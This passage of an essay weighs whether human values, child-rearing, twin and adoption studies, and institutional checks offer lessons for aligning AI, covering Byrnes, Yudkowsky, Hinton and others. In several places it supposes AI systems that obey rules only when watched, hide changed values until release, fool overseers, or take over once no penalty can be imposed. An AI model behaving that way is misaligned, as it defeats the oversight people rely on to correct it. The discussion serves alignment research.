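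Turner and Pope imagine an alien who visits Earth and says its species solved alignment a while ago, but it has forgotten how. It recalls that the aliens built computers out of protein and trained them, perhaps using reinforcement learning with crude rewards for things like detecting carbohydrates, and that some ended up with human values. The alien can't promise the method works for more intelligent minds, but it leaves behind a few billion of the trained computers. Alignment researchers would surely make studying them their top priority, and Turner and Pope think they should treat humans the same way. They acknowledge that the aliens had a purpose and evolution didn't, but the computers would be worth studying either way.

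They want to understand how values form well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the process to get one that presses green buttons instead. They don't conclude that AIs will turn out kind because many people do. They compare this to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that lift far more. The Wright brothers didn't have to repeat the evolution of birds. Wilbur noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and later found a mechanical way to twist a wing.

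Turner and Pope think nobody can rule out a humanlike route to superintelligent alignment without knowing how human kindness works. That seems right, but without that knowledge nobody can predict that it will succeed either. One reader compared their essay to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but leaves out the hard part, which is extracting it. Another reader replied that physicists had tried very hard to extract that energy, while few people had tried to learn about alignment from human values.

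Another reader doubted that anyone values diamonds for their chemical makeup. People may want a scarce symbol of love or wealth, and marketing taught them that diamonds are one. In that case, the process that made people "care about diamonds" missed the original exercise's target. Care for others seems more firmly attached to its object. Most dog owners would press a button that made their dog happy but left them believing it was miserable, rather than one that did the reverse.

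Some readers suspected that human kindness depends on a delicate balance of rewards that evolution took a long time to adjust. One defender of the essay countered that blind people lack all the inborn rewards that depend on sight, but don't appear to care less about others. If so, at least some changes to the reward system leave kindness intact.

### Rewards for sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes has spent years trying to work out the details of this process, although he is far more pessimistic than Turner and Pope about what AI developers will build by default. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem sends four kinds of reward. The kind you get depends on whether your brain has classed someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

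| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend, or someone you admire | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval: it feels good if they think well of you and bad if they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

These rewards can also come from thoughts alone. Byrnes explains why with the example of a large spider. If only the sight of it felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes instead of dealing with the spider. A brain works better if believing that a spider is nearby also feels bad. Similarly, people feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, and feel proud of doing something their friends would admire, even if nobody saw it.

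Byrnes thinks approval matters enormously to most people and probably produces rewards thousands of times a day. He says that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels proud of the plan from the start, because they are telling friends about it or imagining doing so. This means they don't have to wait for the car to get some pleasure from saving. He uses the same reward to explain why people follow social norms when they are alone, and he estimates that something like 99% of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake. The wallet experiment fits this account quite well. Sympathy would explain why the key made a difference, and wanting to be someone others approve of would explain why the money did.

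Suppose you give a robot an ordinary reward by secretly pressing a button whenever you notice it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want you to notice it following rules, so it would be willing to break them when you weren't looking. People with a strong approval reward have a harder time cheating, because that reward comes from their own brain and they know what they did.

Byrnes thinks sociopaths get little reward from either sympathy or approval. This matters for AI because some sociopaths are very capable. He describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who now runs research at a major university. A reader objected that humans are our only example of general intelligence and are deeply social, so perhaps nobody can understand other minds well without coming to care about them. Byrnes replied that even people with normal consciences can understand their enemies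 without caring about them. People lock prison doors because they know the prisoners want to leave, and torturers rely on their victims having feelings.

That is good evidence that someone can understand others without caring about them. The more specific theory is less certain, because the brain circuit it relies on is still hypothetical. Questionnaire studies also find that people with psychopathic traits tend to want status and admiration, though they care less about belonging and get less pleasure from kindness. Byrnes distinguishes between the desire for admiration, which he thinks is very weak in a typical sociopath, and the desire for dominance, which may be strong. He adds that a sociopath might seek admiration as a means to something else. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test.

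### What a mind without them would do

Byrnes drew the consequences for AI in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. An imaginary optimist tells him that almost no mind anyone has met, human or language model, is a ruthless sociopath. Byrnes agrees that this would be a bizarre thing to expect of a random object. But a random object, such as a lump of dirt, can't found and run an innovative company. An AI that could do so would need some way to find actions that work, and he thinks only two ways are known:

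- **Planning toward outcomes.** The AI wants something to happen and searches for actions that will bring it about. By default, it will use any means that works. If it wants a person to be happy, it may drug them, and a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught.
- **Imitation.** The AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities this way, and pick up ordinary human decency along with them.

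Byrnes doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world to live in, and to consider whether they would make comparable progress in the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they couldn't unless they kept updating their weights, and those updates would need some objective standard to separate good ideas from bad ones. Over the centuries, he argues, what the models learned from that standard would outweigh what they had learned from human text, including any decency they had picked up from it.

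Several readers thought Byrnes had reached his conclusion too quickly. One thought it more likely than not that developers could keep AIs nice by training their character both at the start and throughout later learning. This reader pointed out that people also keep learning all their lives, but they interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. Another asked whether an AI could learn to imitate how humans invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the process by which the person changed.

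Language models have since gone further beyond their training text than we would expect from Byrnes's argument, so more now depends on whether training them to achieve results makes them less decent. The o3 experiment is some evidence that it can, but the experiment involved no safety training, so it doesn't show that continued character training would fail.

Byrnes hopes developers can give an AI the human rewards, but says that nobody knows how and that it won't happen unless someone does it deliberately. In humans, these rewards also work in a child who has a human body and grows up among people at human speed. One reader asked whose approval would matter to such an AI. People don't care what birds think of their lunch, and an AI might similarly not care what people think.

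Another reader suggested that an intelligent AI wouldn't need a special reward, since a good reputation is useful in an uncertain world. Byrnes compared this to wearing boots in the snow, which he used to do as a general rule. Now that he understands the reason for the rule, he sometimes leaves his boots at home. A clever, selfish AI would likewise treat people well only while it had a reason to.

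Building in sympathy without approval might also be dangerous. Byrnes notes that sympathy on its own gives people some motivation to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against their wishes. He thinks most people don't want to do this because approval motivates them more strongly not to.

### When power is unequal

A common reply to Turner and Pope is that people are good to each other largely because they have similar power and need each other. Someone who cheats the neighbours may need their help next month, and the neighbours can also band together against a cheat. A person who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood might never learn to consider anyone else, and a superintelligence would be in a similar position.

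Experiments give this some support. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had 478 people play a game in which leaders decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves in ways that reduced the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers and when the rules gave them more choices. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them over time.

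The sums in such games are small, but history includes cases with much higher stakes. In Belgium, King Leopold II ruled under a constitution, and parliament extended the vote and restricted child labour during his reign. He also personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. There his agents used hostage-taking and mutilation to force people to collect rubber, and historians' estimates of the dead run into the millions. The same man did far more harm where nobody could stop him. (The two countries differed in many other ways, of course, including how Europeans regarded the people who lived there.)

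Diplomats in New York provide a cleaner comparison, because until late 2002 they could all ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats had run up about 246 unpaid violations each per year, while those from several countries, including Norway and Sweden, had none. Violations fell by about 98% when the city started taking away offenders' diplomatic plates, but some diplomats had been obeying the rules without that enforcement.

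Selection may have given people consciences because they depended on one another, but people still act on conscience when it brings them no benefit. The argument from evolution relies on drives outlasting their original function in this way. People still enjoy sweetness when it does nothing for their genetic fitness, and a kidney donor still cares about a stranger who can do nothing in return. Anyone who accepts the first example as evidence should accept the second too. We don't know whether a conscience can develop in someone who never needs other people, or survive decades of always getting one's way, and Bendahan's honest leaders are a reason for doubt.

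### Minds that can copy and edit themselves

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out two limits on how people can satisfy a desire for approval. We can't rewrite our brains to set our inner judge to "approve", and other people are hard to fool for long. Someone who pretends to be a billionaire, for example, usually gets found out. An AI might be able to rewrite its inner judge and keep people fooled, and Byrnes has similar concerns. A reader of Turner and Pope argued that what we call human values are just the parts of us that stay stable under our present limits. If we could edit ourselves without restriction, different parts might be stable.

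A mind that cares about others has a reason to protect that care. A father would refuse a pill that made him happier by ending his love for his daughter, because he'd foresee what would happen to her. Any planner has this kind of reason to preserve its goals. But Byrnes thinks approval makes people less attached to their current values than a pure planner would be. They want to have the desires their friends and idols would admire, and are often glad that their values have changed over the years. An AI like this might be easier to correct than a pure planner, but might also drift, especially if it came to admire the wrong people or other AIs.

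Copying an AI also copies any hidden flaw, whereas a dishonest nurse has honest colleagues. But if developers produced one mind that was good enough, they could copy it as often as they liked, so they wouldn't need a process that makes most minds good.

### How people treat weaker beings

Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and a superintelligence that treated us as we treat chickens would be a catastrophe. We have often treated weaker humans terribly too. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army and later stepped down from the presidency, which few people in his position had done, but he also held people in slavery until he died.

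Byrnes's theory suggests how someone can be trustworthy toward some people and cruel to others. Sympathy can fail if people don't think about the victims, don't see them as persons, regard them as enemies or as unimportant, or believe the victims are doing fine. People also have an incentive to make it fail, because another's suffering feels bad and they can relieve that feeling by looking away or finding a reason why the suffering doesn't count, as well as by helping. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone doesn't look away, and suggests that approval is part of the answer, since it's pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person.

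Some people do care about much weaker beings, however. One defender of Turner and Pope, a vegan, pointed out that developers need to make only one artificial system kind to weaker beings, not a whole civilization, and that they can study the people who already are. Whole countries have occasionally made sacrifices too. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of its national income a year between 1807 and 1867, for the benefit of people who couldn't vote in Britain or repay it. These cases prove that powerful people can care about the powerless, but not that they are likely to. Nobody knows whether the same concern would extend across a much larger gap in intelligence.

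Even a willing helper may not know what a much simpler being would want. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, explores this through imaginary memoirs by humans who are aligned with ants:

- Some humans only do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when a plague kills the colonies.
- Others get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't even understand the idea of an anteater farm.
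- Another group may study freely but can only take actions that ants would recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal.
- In the most ambitious version, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, though its members disagree about this.

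Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory, and suspects that many people who work on alignment don't have in mind an AI that is to us as we are to ants. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because people, unlike ants, can ask questions and follow explanations. A good doctor can get meaningful consent from a patient who knows no biochemistry. But the doctor must be able to describe the choice in terms the patient understands, and a superintelligence may have options that nobody could describe to us.

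### Trust without limits

Few people would give a stranger unlimited power because the stranger had returned a wallet. Someone in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* was more hopeful, arguing that even the most powerful rulers in history had to worry about losing power and dying, and had to give something up to help their subjects. Anyone in control of an obedient superintelligence could make everyone better off just by asking, so they would need only slightly more kindness than cruelty. The same person worried that a sadist might get control instead, which could be worse than everyone dying.

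Kindness is easier when it requires less sacrifice, but people have sometimes been unwilling to make even a small one. They have driven species they liked to extinction because they wanted the land for something else. Carlsmith gives a better answer, which is that developers can aim for an AI that others can still correct.

### Whether human values are worth copying

Even if developers learned how to give an AI human values, they might not want to. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that humanity's moral record suggests an AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They consider what would happen if an AI came across "evolutionary debunking arguments", which use the origins of our values to cast doubt on them.

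If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer have a good reason to believe it, though it could still be true (one species is native there). If people have certain values only because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, perhaps they have no good reason to hold them either. Some philosophers apply this argument to all of morality, and others only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

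These arguments are very controversial, but Dale and Saad don't rely on them being correct, since an AI might be persuaded by a bad one. Developers could try to remove them from its training data, but a capable AI would probably find them anyway, and might conclude that someone had hidden them for a reason. Training it to respond to the good ones is also risky. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribalism might also reject the special concern people have for their friends and families. It might hide its new values until after its release, like a child in a strict religious home who keeps quiet about their doubts until they leave.

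Dale and Saad therefore think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. As a test, developers could show the members fake evidence that we believe early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single refusal would save the person. The parliament wouldn't help where doing nothing is dangerous, such as when driving on a highway, or if all the members shared the same flaw.

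This is a good reason not to copy human values wholesale, but Turner and Pope mainly want to understand the process that produces them. If Byrnes is right that the brain's division of people into friends and enemies determines whether their suffering feels bad or good, a designer who understood the circuit could try to build one without the enemy setting. The designer couldn't use debunking arguments to decide which parts to keep, though. Natural selection produced compassion as well as the desire for revenge, so anyone who rejects revenge because of its origins needs some other reason to keep compassion.

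## Child-rearing as evidence that good values can be taught

Designers who knew exactly which human values to keep would still need a way to instil them, and parents seem to have one. Parents can't look inside a child's mind or edit it. They can only praise or punish the behaviour they see, much as developers reward some of an AI's answers. Yet most children come to hold the values sincerely, and as adults they don't steal even when nobody would find out.

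The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks AI researchers should look to child-rearing for help. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she writes that people have always faced the alignment problem with their children, and that caregivers somehow solve it. But her standard of success is looser than most developers'. Each generation faces a new environment, so she wants children to be able to change or reject the values they were given. A daughter who leaves her parents' church can be a success by that standard, but developers would be alarmed if their AI dropped the rules they gave it.

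In 1950, Alan Turing compared training a machine to raising a child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) extends the comparison, proposing that developers align an AI at first, then gradually loosen their control as it develops, as parents do. This is sensible only if the AI has internalized the values it was taught early on.

### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing"

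In a chatroom conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander gave the example of a child who is punished for stealing. The child might learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught stealing". Sociopaths seem to learn only the second rule, but most people develop a real aversion to stealing that grows into a wider sense of ethics. Yudkowsky expects AIs to learn the second rule and to steal once nobody can punish them. Alexander asked why AIs should turn out differently from most children.

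Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold is only part of the cause, since an animal without the right inborn machinery would just get cold. Growing a coat in response to cold takes more of this machinery than growing one regardless, because the animal also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its fur. In his view, a parent's kindness and discipline similarly trigger responses that selection built into human children, and the same treatment would not trigger them in a different sort of mind.

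Yudkowsky had used the analogy in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, hosted on Read the Sequences. The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain takes a lever from an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, and finds that it gives his own ship the same ability. Yudkowsky compares upbringing to the lever. People notice upbringing because it is visible and varies from home to home, but overlook the machinery in the brain because it is hidden and much the same in everyone. To show that upbringing depends on this machinery, he suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon. He also points out that children don't simply copy what surrounds them, since those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages end up speaking a true language with its own grammar. He concludes that an AI built to maximize paperclips would still do so after a childhood with loving parents.

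The essay describes programmers who write an AI's mind line by line. Its argument is weaker against language models, which learn about guilt, kindness and getting caught before developers start rewarding their conduct. The rewards therefore have existing knowledge to act on. But a model's response to a lesson comes from a different mechanism than a child's, so the same lesson could have a different effect.

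Alexander asked why engineers couldn't find out what makes children learn "don't steal" and build an AI the same way. Yudkowsky replied that gradient descent on an enormous network won't produce anything like a human, whose inborn wiring has to be encoded in a small genome. He added that children become moral because many things go right together, and that getting one or even three of them right in an AI wouldn't be enough. He was objecting to current methods, since he wrote in his 2008 essay that silicon could probably do whatever carbon does.

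### Are young children just bad at not getting caught?

Alexander also offered an explanation that needs no moral instinct. A five-year-old who wants a cookie tries out two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught." Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they'll get caught, so the second rule keeps leading to punishment. The child settles on "never steal" and never tests the other rule again, even decades later, when it would work. If that's right, developers might get the same result by reliably catching an AI's misbehavior while the AI is still naive.

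Yudkowsky said that the Soviets had believed something similar and tried to raise a selfless "New Soviet Human" by training children in particular ways, but got ordinary humans. He also cited a logic puzzle in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. People do much better when the rule is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, which suggests an inborn talent for spotting cheats. He thought that experimental psychology as a whole was evidence against the idea that the mind has no instincts. He accepted that a child might learn an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, in the way Alexander described.

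The Soviet example is weak evidence. Most Soviet children still lived with their parents, and their society often rewarded people for appearing selfless. Alexander's imaginary child would learn to appear selfless too. Communist rule also changed some values. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that East Germans wanted the state to do much more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear.

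Experiments with children test the two explanations more directly. If Alexander's explanation is complete, we would expect children not to help others until someone has rewarded them for it, to treat moral rules like any other rules, and to become more honest when they are punished often.

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds would help an experimenter who dropped things and pretended to be unable to reach them. Without praise or reward, 22 of 24 children helped at least once. In a later study, 20-month-olds who had received a toy each time they helped went on to help less than those who had received nothing, whereas a simple reward-learner would have helped more.

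Judith Smetana asked children aged about two and a half to nearly five about misbehaviour at nursery school. The children thought hitting or taking someone's things would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but they were more willing to excuse misbehaviour like putting toys away in the wrong place. Adults punish both kinds of misbehaviour, so punishment alone doesn't explain why children distinguish them, though adults may also give different reasons for the two kinds of rule.

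Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools in 2011. One school beat children for misbehaving and the other mostly told them off. When an experimenter left children alone with a toy they weren't supposed to look at, most looked. Those from the harsher school were more likely to lie about it and better at keeping up the lie. The children were not randomly assigned to the schools, but harsh punishment seems to have taught them to avoid getting caught.

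So Yudkowsky is probably right that moral education depends a good deal on what children already have in them. Alexander's mechanism could still explain how they acquire particular rules. The West African result is a reason to doubt that we can make an AI honest mainly by penalising the dishonesty we detect.

### What twins and adoptees reveal

If parents teach values by rewarding and punishing, children from the same home should end up with similar values. But siblings also share genes, and twins offer a way to separate the two influences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds grow up in one home at the same time. Researchers therefore divide the differences between people into three parts:

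- *A*, the part due to genes;
- *C*, the part due to shared upbringing, meaning whatever makes children from one home alike apart from genes;
- *E*, everything else, including friends, accidents and errors of measurement.

The parts add up to 1. The correlation between twins is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. For identical twins it should be *A* + *C*, and for fraternal twins ½*A* + *C*. Subtracting one from the other gives

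*A* = 2 × (identical − fraternal) and *C* = 2 × fraternal − identical.

In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked American male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they were. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. So *A* is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, *C* is 0.84 − 0.62 = 0.22, and the remaining 0.38 is *E*. Using a fuller statistical model, the researchers attributed 44% of the variation to genes and 18% to shared upbringing. When the same men recalled how religious they had been while growing up, the figures were 12% and 56%. Their parents' influence was apparently strong while they lived at home and faded afterwards.

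Other researchers have made similar estimates for conduct and politics. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin used parents' ratings of kindness and helpfulness in 9,424 pairs of British twins. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing studied the politics of American adults.

| Trait | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
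| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antisocial conduct | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Prosocial conduct at age 2 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Prosocial conduct at age 7 | 61% | 3% | 36% |
| Religiousness while growing up, as recalled | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness as an adult | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Political conservatism | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Attachment to a political party | 14% | 41% | 45% |

Parents seem to have more influence over which groups their children join than over how they behave. Children often get their church and political party from their upbringing, while how fervently they believe and how kind they are depend more on genes. Estimates from twin studies assume, among other things, that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that matter. People also tend to marry those who share their politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and so makes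 upbringing look more important than it is.

Adoption helps separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, because adoptive parents supply the home but not the genes. In a 1984 study, Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues compared the criminal records of Danish adoptees with those of their biological and adoptive parents. Of sons whose biological and adoptive parents had no convictions, 13.5% had a conviction themselves. The figure was 14.7% if only an adoptive parent had one, 20% if only a biological parent did, and 24.5% if both an adoptive and a biological parent did. Even in the last group, about three-quarters of the sons had no conviction.

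These results count against a strong version of Alexander's explanation. If conscience depended mainly on being caught, siblings should have turned out more alike, because some parents are far more watchful than others. The results don't refute a weaker version, because a bold child and a timid one in the same home may have very different experiences of getting caught.

### What ordinary homes cannot show

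It would be a mistake to conclude that upbringing hardly matters. If a gardener gives every tomato plant enough water, watering explains none of the differences between the plants, and they would all die without it. Nearly every home in these studies fed and comforted its children, talked to them and objected when they stole. Anything that all the homes provided can't show up as variation between them. (Genes can be hidden in the same way. They give people two arms, but few of the differences in how many arms people have are genetic.)

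Researchers have studied children from Romanian orphanages, where one adult might look after a large group of infants, to learn what happens without ordinary care. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 on 165 Romanian children whom British families had adopted as infants or toddlers. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution grew up much like children adopted within Britain. Those who had spent longer were more likely to be inattentive, to show features of autism and to be overfamiliar with strangers. These differences lasted into adulthood despite years in a good home, but about a fifth of this longer-stay group had none of the problems at any age.

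A trial in Bucharest gives more direct evidence about conscience. Researchers took 136 young children living in institutions and assigned half of them at random to foster families. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues assessed them at about age 12. On average, children who had lived in institutions were more callous, showing less guilt and concern for others, than children who never had. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys who weren't, but the researchers found no such benefit for girls. Because the assignment was random, the difference among the boys is good evidence that care itself affects concern for others.

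This fits the coat analogy well, since an animal that grows a coat in response to cold needs both the machinery and the cold. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping to raise an AI. Parents succeed with a child whose inborn machinery is close to their own, in a home that provides what such children need, and they don't have to know what that machinery or those needs are. AI developers can't count on having similar machinery or an environment that provides what it needs.

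### Inherited values or learned ones

In 2022, Geoffrey Miller used findings like these to criticise shard theory, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how people come to have values. In this theory, a baby starts with crude inborn rewards, and each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. Over the years, these learned influences, or "shards", become the person's values. Miller objected that moral, religious and political values are substantially heritable, which he wouldn't expect if people built them up from experience and a few simple rewards.

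Turner answered that mathematical ability is also heritable, although our ancestors had no use for algebra and the genome presumably doesn't encode any. Genes might make some people better at mathematics by affecting how quickly certain brain regions learn or how they are wired at the start. Values could be heritable in the same way, without the genome encoding any particular value. Turner also doubts that the genome could refer to a concept like honesty, since each brain learns that concept for itself and genes can't specify in advance where in the brain it will end up.

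Turner is right that heritability doesn't show how genes affect values. Miller's figures rule out a theory in which genes make no difference to values, but not one in which they act through learning. Still, shard theory is incomplete until someone explains which inborn settings matter. One reader asked how far an AI's settings could differ from a human's before its values stopped being recognisable. People's settings vary and most people turn out decent, so the settings don't have to be exactly right. But human brains are much more similar to each other than to an AI, so this variation doesn't show how far an AI's settings could differ.

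The same reader liked shard theory because it explains why people who already care about other things don't want an electrode in their brain's pleasure circuits. Miller replied that billions of people do trick their own reward systems, with social media, television and video games. He wanted the theory to explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't.

### A mother controlled by her baby

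Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, compares the AI to the parent rather than the child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said there was only one model of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing", namely "a mother being controlled by her baby", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He therefore wanted companies to give AIs "maternal instincts", and warned: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." According to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how anyone would do this technically.

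Hinton expands on this in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), saying that evolution put a huge amount of work into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring about people, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because the baby would suffer. If one AI mother went rogue, the others would have to restrain her. He also thinks early lessons matter, so he wants developers to choose training data more carefully, just as he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

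He has kept to the idea since, though with little sign of progress. In September 2026 he said that present AIs' "main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In Tenerife the following month, he questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective drive that would last if it could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He was less confident than he had been with Zhao. He also said that "we're toast" if we don't make AIs really care about us.

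Babies and mothers aren't the only example. Rabies makes a dog bite, and some fungi steer the ants they infect, though neither example is reassuring for people. The word "controlled" is a more serious problem. A crying baby can get its mother's attention, but it can't correct her if she is wrong about what is good for it. She decides when it sleeps, and she takes it to be vaccinated even if it screams. An AI that related to us as a mother does to her baby would be close to a sovereign AI, whose values have to be good because nobody can overrule it. In reply, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed something nearer to a corrigible AI. According to illuminem, he wanted hard-wired guardrails, including "submission to humans" and empathy.

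Other critics doubt that an AI could have maternal instincts. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry and physiology, and argues that people use the metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering solution. The critics quoted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agree with Thagard, but also argue that a machine's show of emotion would be merely strategic.

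Thagard's objection would be decisive only if care required those particular chemicals, rather than their effects. Oxytocin, for instance, affects behaviour by changing how brain cells respond, and another mechanism might have the same effect. But nobody can reproduce these effects without knowing what they are, so the complaint about missing engineering is fair, and Hinton has more or less conceded it.

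### What made the mother care

The AI has a different part in each version of the family analogy.

| Version | The AI is | People are | Where the care comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander and Gopnik | The child | The parents | Upbringing, plus whatever the child brings to it |
| Hinton | The mother | The babies | Developers, who take the place of evolution |

In Hinton's example, natural selection, not the baby, made the mother care, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. This example of a strong mind serving a weak one is therefore a product of the same process that pessimists cite as a failure of alignment. *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* (2025) proposes that attachment to offspring began as a loss of appetite after spawning, which stopped parents from eating their young.

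Parental care can also go to the wrong recipient. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick begs in the right way. An AI that cared about whatever seemed helpless might likewise neglect us for something else, as the imagined superintelligent dog might neglect its owner for one it designed. But adoptive parents devote decades to children they aren't related to. Adoption is better evidence for Hinton's view than ordinary motherhood, because it shows that strong and lasting care for a weaker being doesn't require kinship, and an AI isn't kin to its developers.

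*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) argues that an AI has to be a child before it can be a mother, and tests this in a very small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. A "child" network can bring water, replace bad water, or continue a task that earns it a reward. A "mother" network supervises it for a while and then leaves. Balogh first proves that if nothing in a network's objective or inputs depends on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful, so care has to come from outside the network's own objective.

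Balogh supplies it in three parts: a fixed definition of harm, a learned score from 0 to 1 for how acceptable each action is, and a veto on actions that score below 0.5 when a better one is available. The score takes the future into account. Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to help. Doing its own task harms nobody yet but leaves too little time to help safely, so that action scores only 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action the veto permits.

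A veto is safer than weighing care against reward. Suppose the network scored each action by multiplying the action's value to itself by the action's acceptability. Helping, worth 3 and fully acceptable, would score 3. Ignoring the person, with an acceptability of 0.2, would score higher once the network's own task was worth more than 15. With the veto, the network helps no matter how much its own task is worth. After further learning, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

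This result depends on nobody tampering with the veto, and Balogh has no general proof that the child would choose to keep it. The network is like a mother who can't neglect her baby, whereas Hinton wants an AI like a mother who could but doesn't want to. Such a mother would have a good reason to stay that way, like the father who refuses the pill. But this applies only to a mind that already cares, and human mothers came to care through half a billion years of selection, before any of them could consider whether to stop.

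## Institutions that keep powerful agents in check

Hospitals don't depend on every nurse being perfectly honest, so they check licences, count the morphine, and often require a second nurse to watch when anyone takes some out. These precautions might have kept the record of a nurse who never cheated a patient clean even if she had been a little less honest.

Some people see such institutions as evidence about AI. Soldiers have the weapons, but in most countries they obey civilians who have none. Trustees usually know more about investing than the people whose money they manage, and most don't steal it. Presidents command the police and still leave office when they lose an election. So institutions can keep agents loyal to people who are weaker or know less, even if the agents' characters are far from perfect. Voudouris and colleagues had institutions like these in mind when they called delegation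 to human agents "tolerably safe". If the same is true of AI, people could be safe with an AI whose values are somewhat wrong.

### The principal–agent problem

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. The principal–agent problem is that agents have their own interests and often know things the principal doesn't. A mechanic who earns money from each repair may say you need new brakes, and you probably can't tell whether you do.

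Principals can protect themselves by selecting agents carefully, monitoring them, and paying them in ways that reward good work. They can divide power, for example by requiring different people to approve a payment and send it. They can also rely on norms to guide agents in situations nobody discussed in advance. AI developers do similar things when they test a model before releasing it, monitor it with other programs, train it with rewards, and limit what it can access.

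Monitoring and incentives work together. Suppose a cashier could steal $500, with a 10% chance of losing a job that is worth $20,000 to her. Her expected loss is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, so stealing doesn't pay. In general, a purely selfish agent stays honest if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the loss if caught and *G* is the gain. If the cashier could take $1 million, the same camera and the same job wouldn't stop her. An AI takeover would be a far more extreme case, because the gain would be enormous and a successful takeover would leave nobody able to impose the loss.

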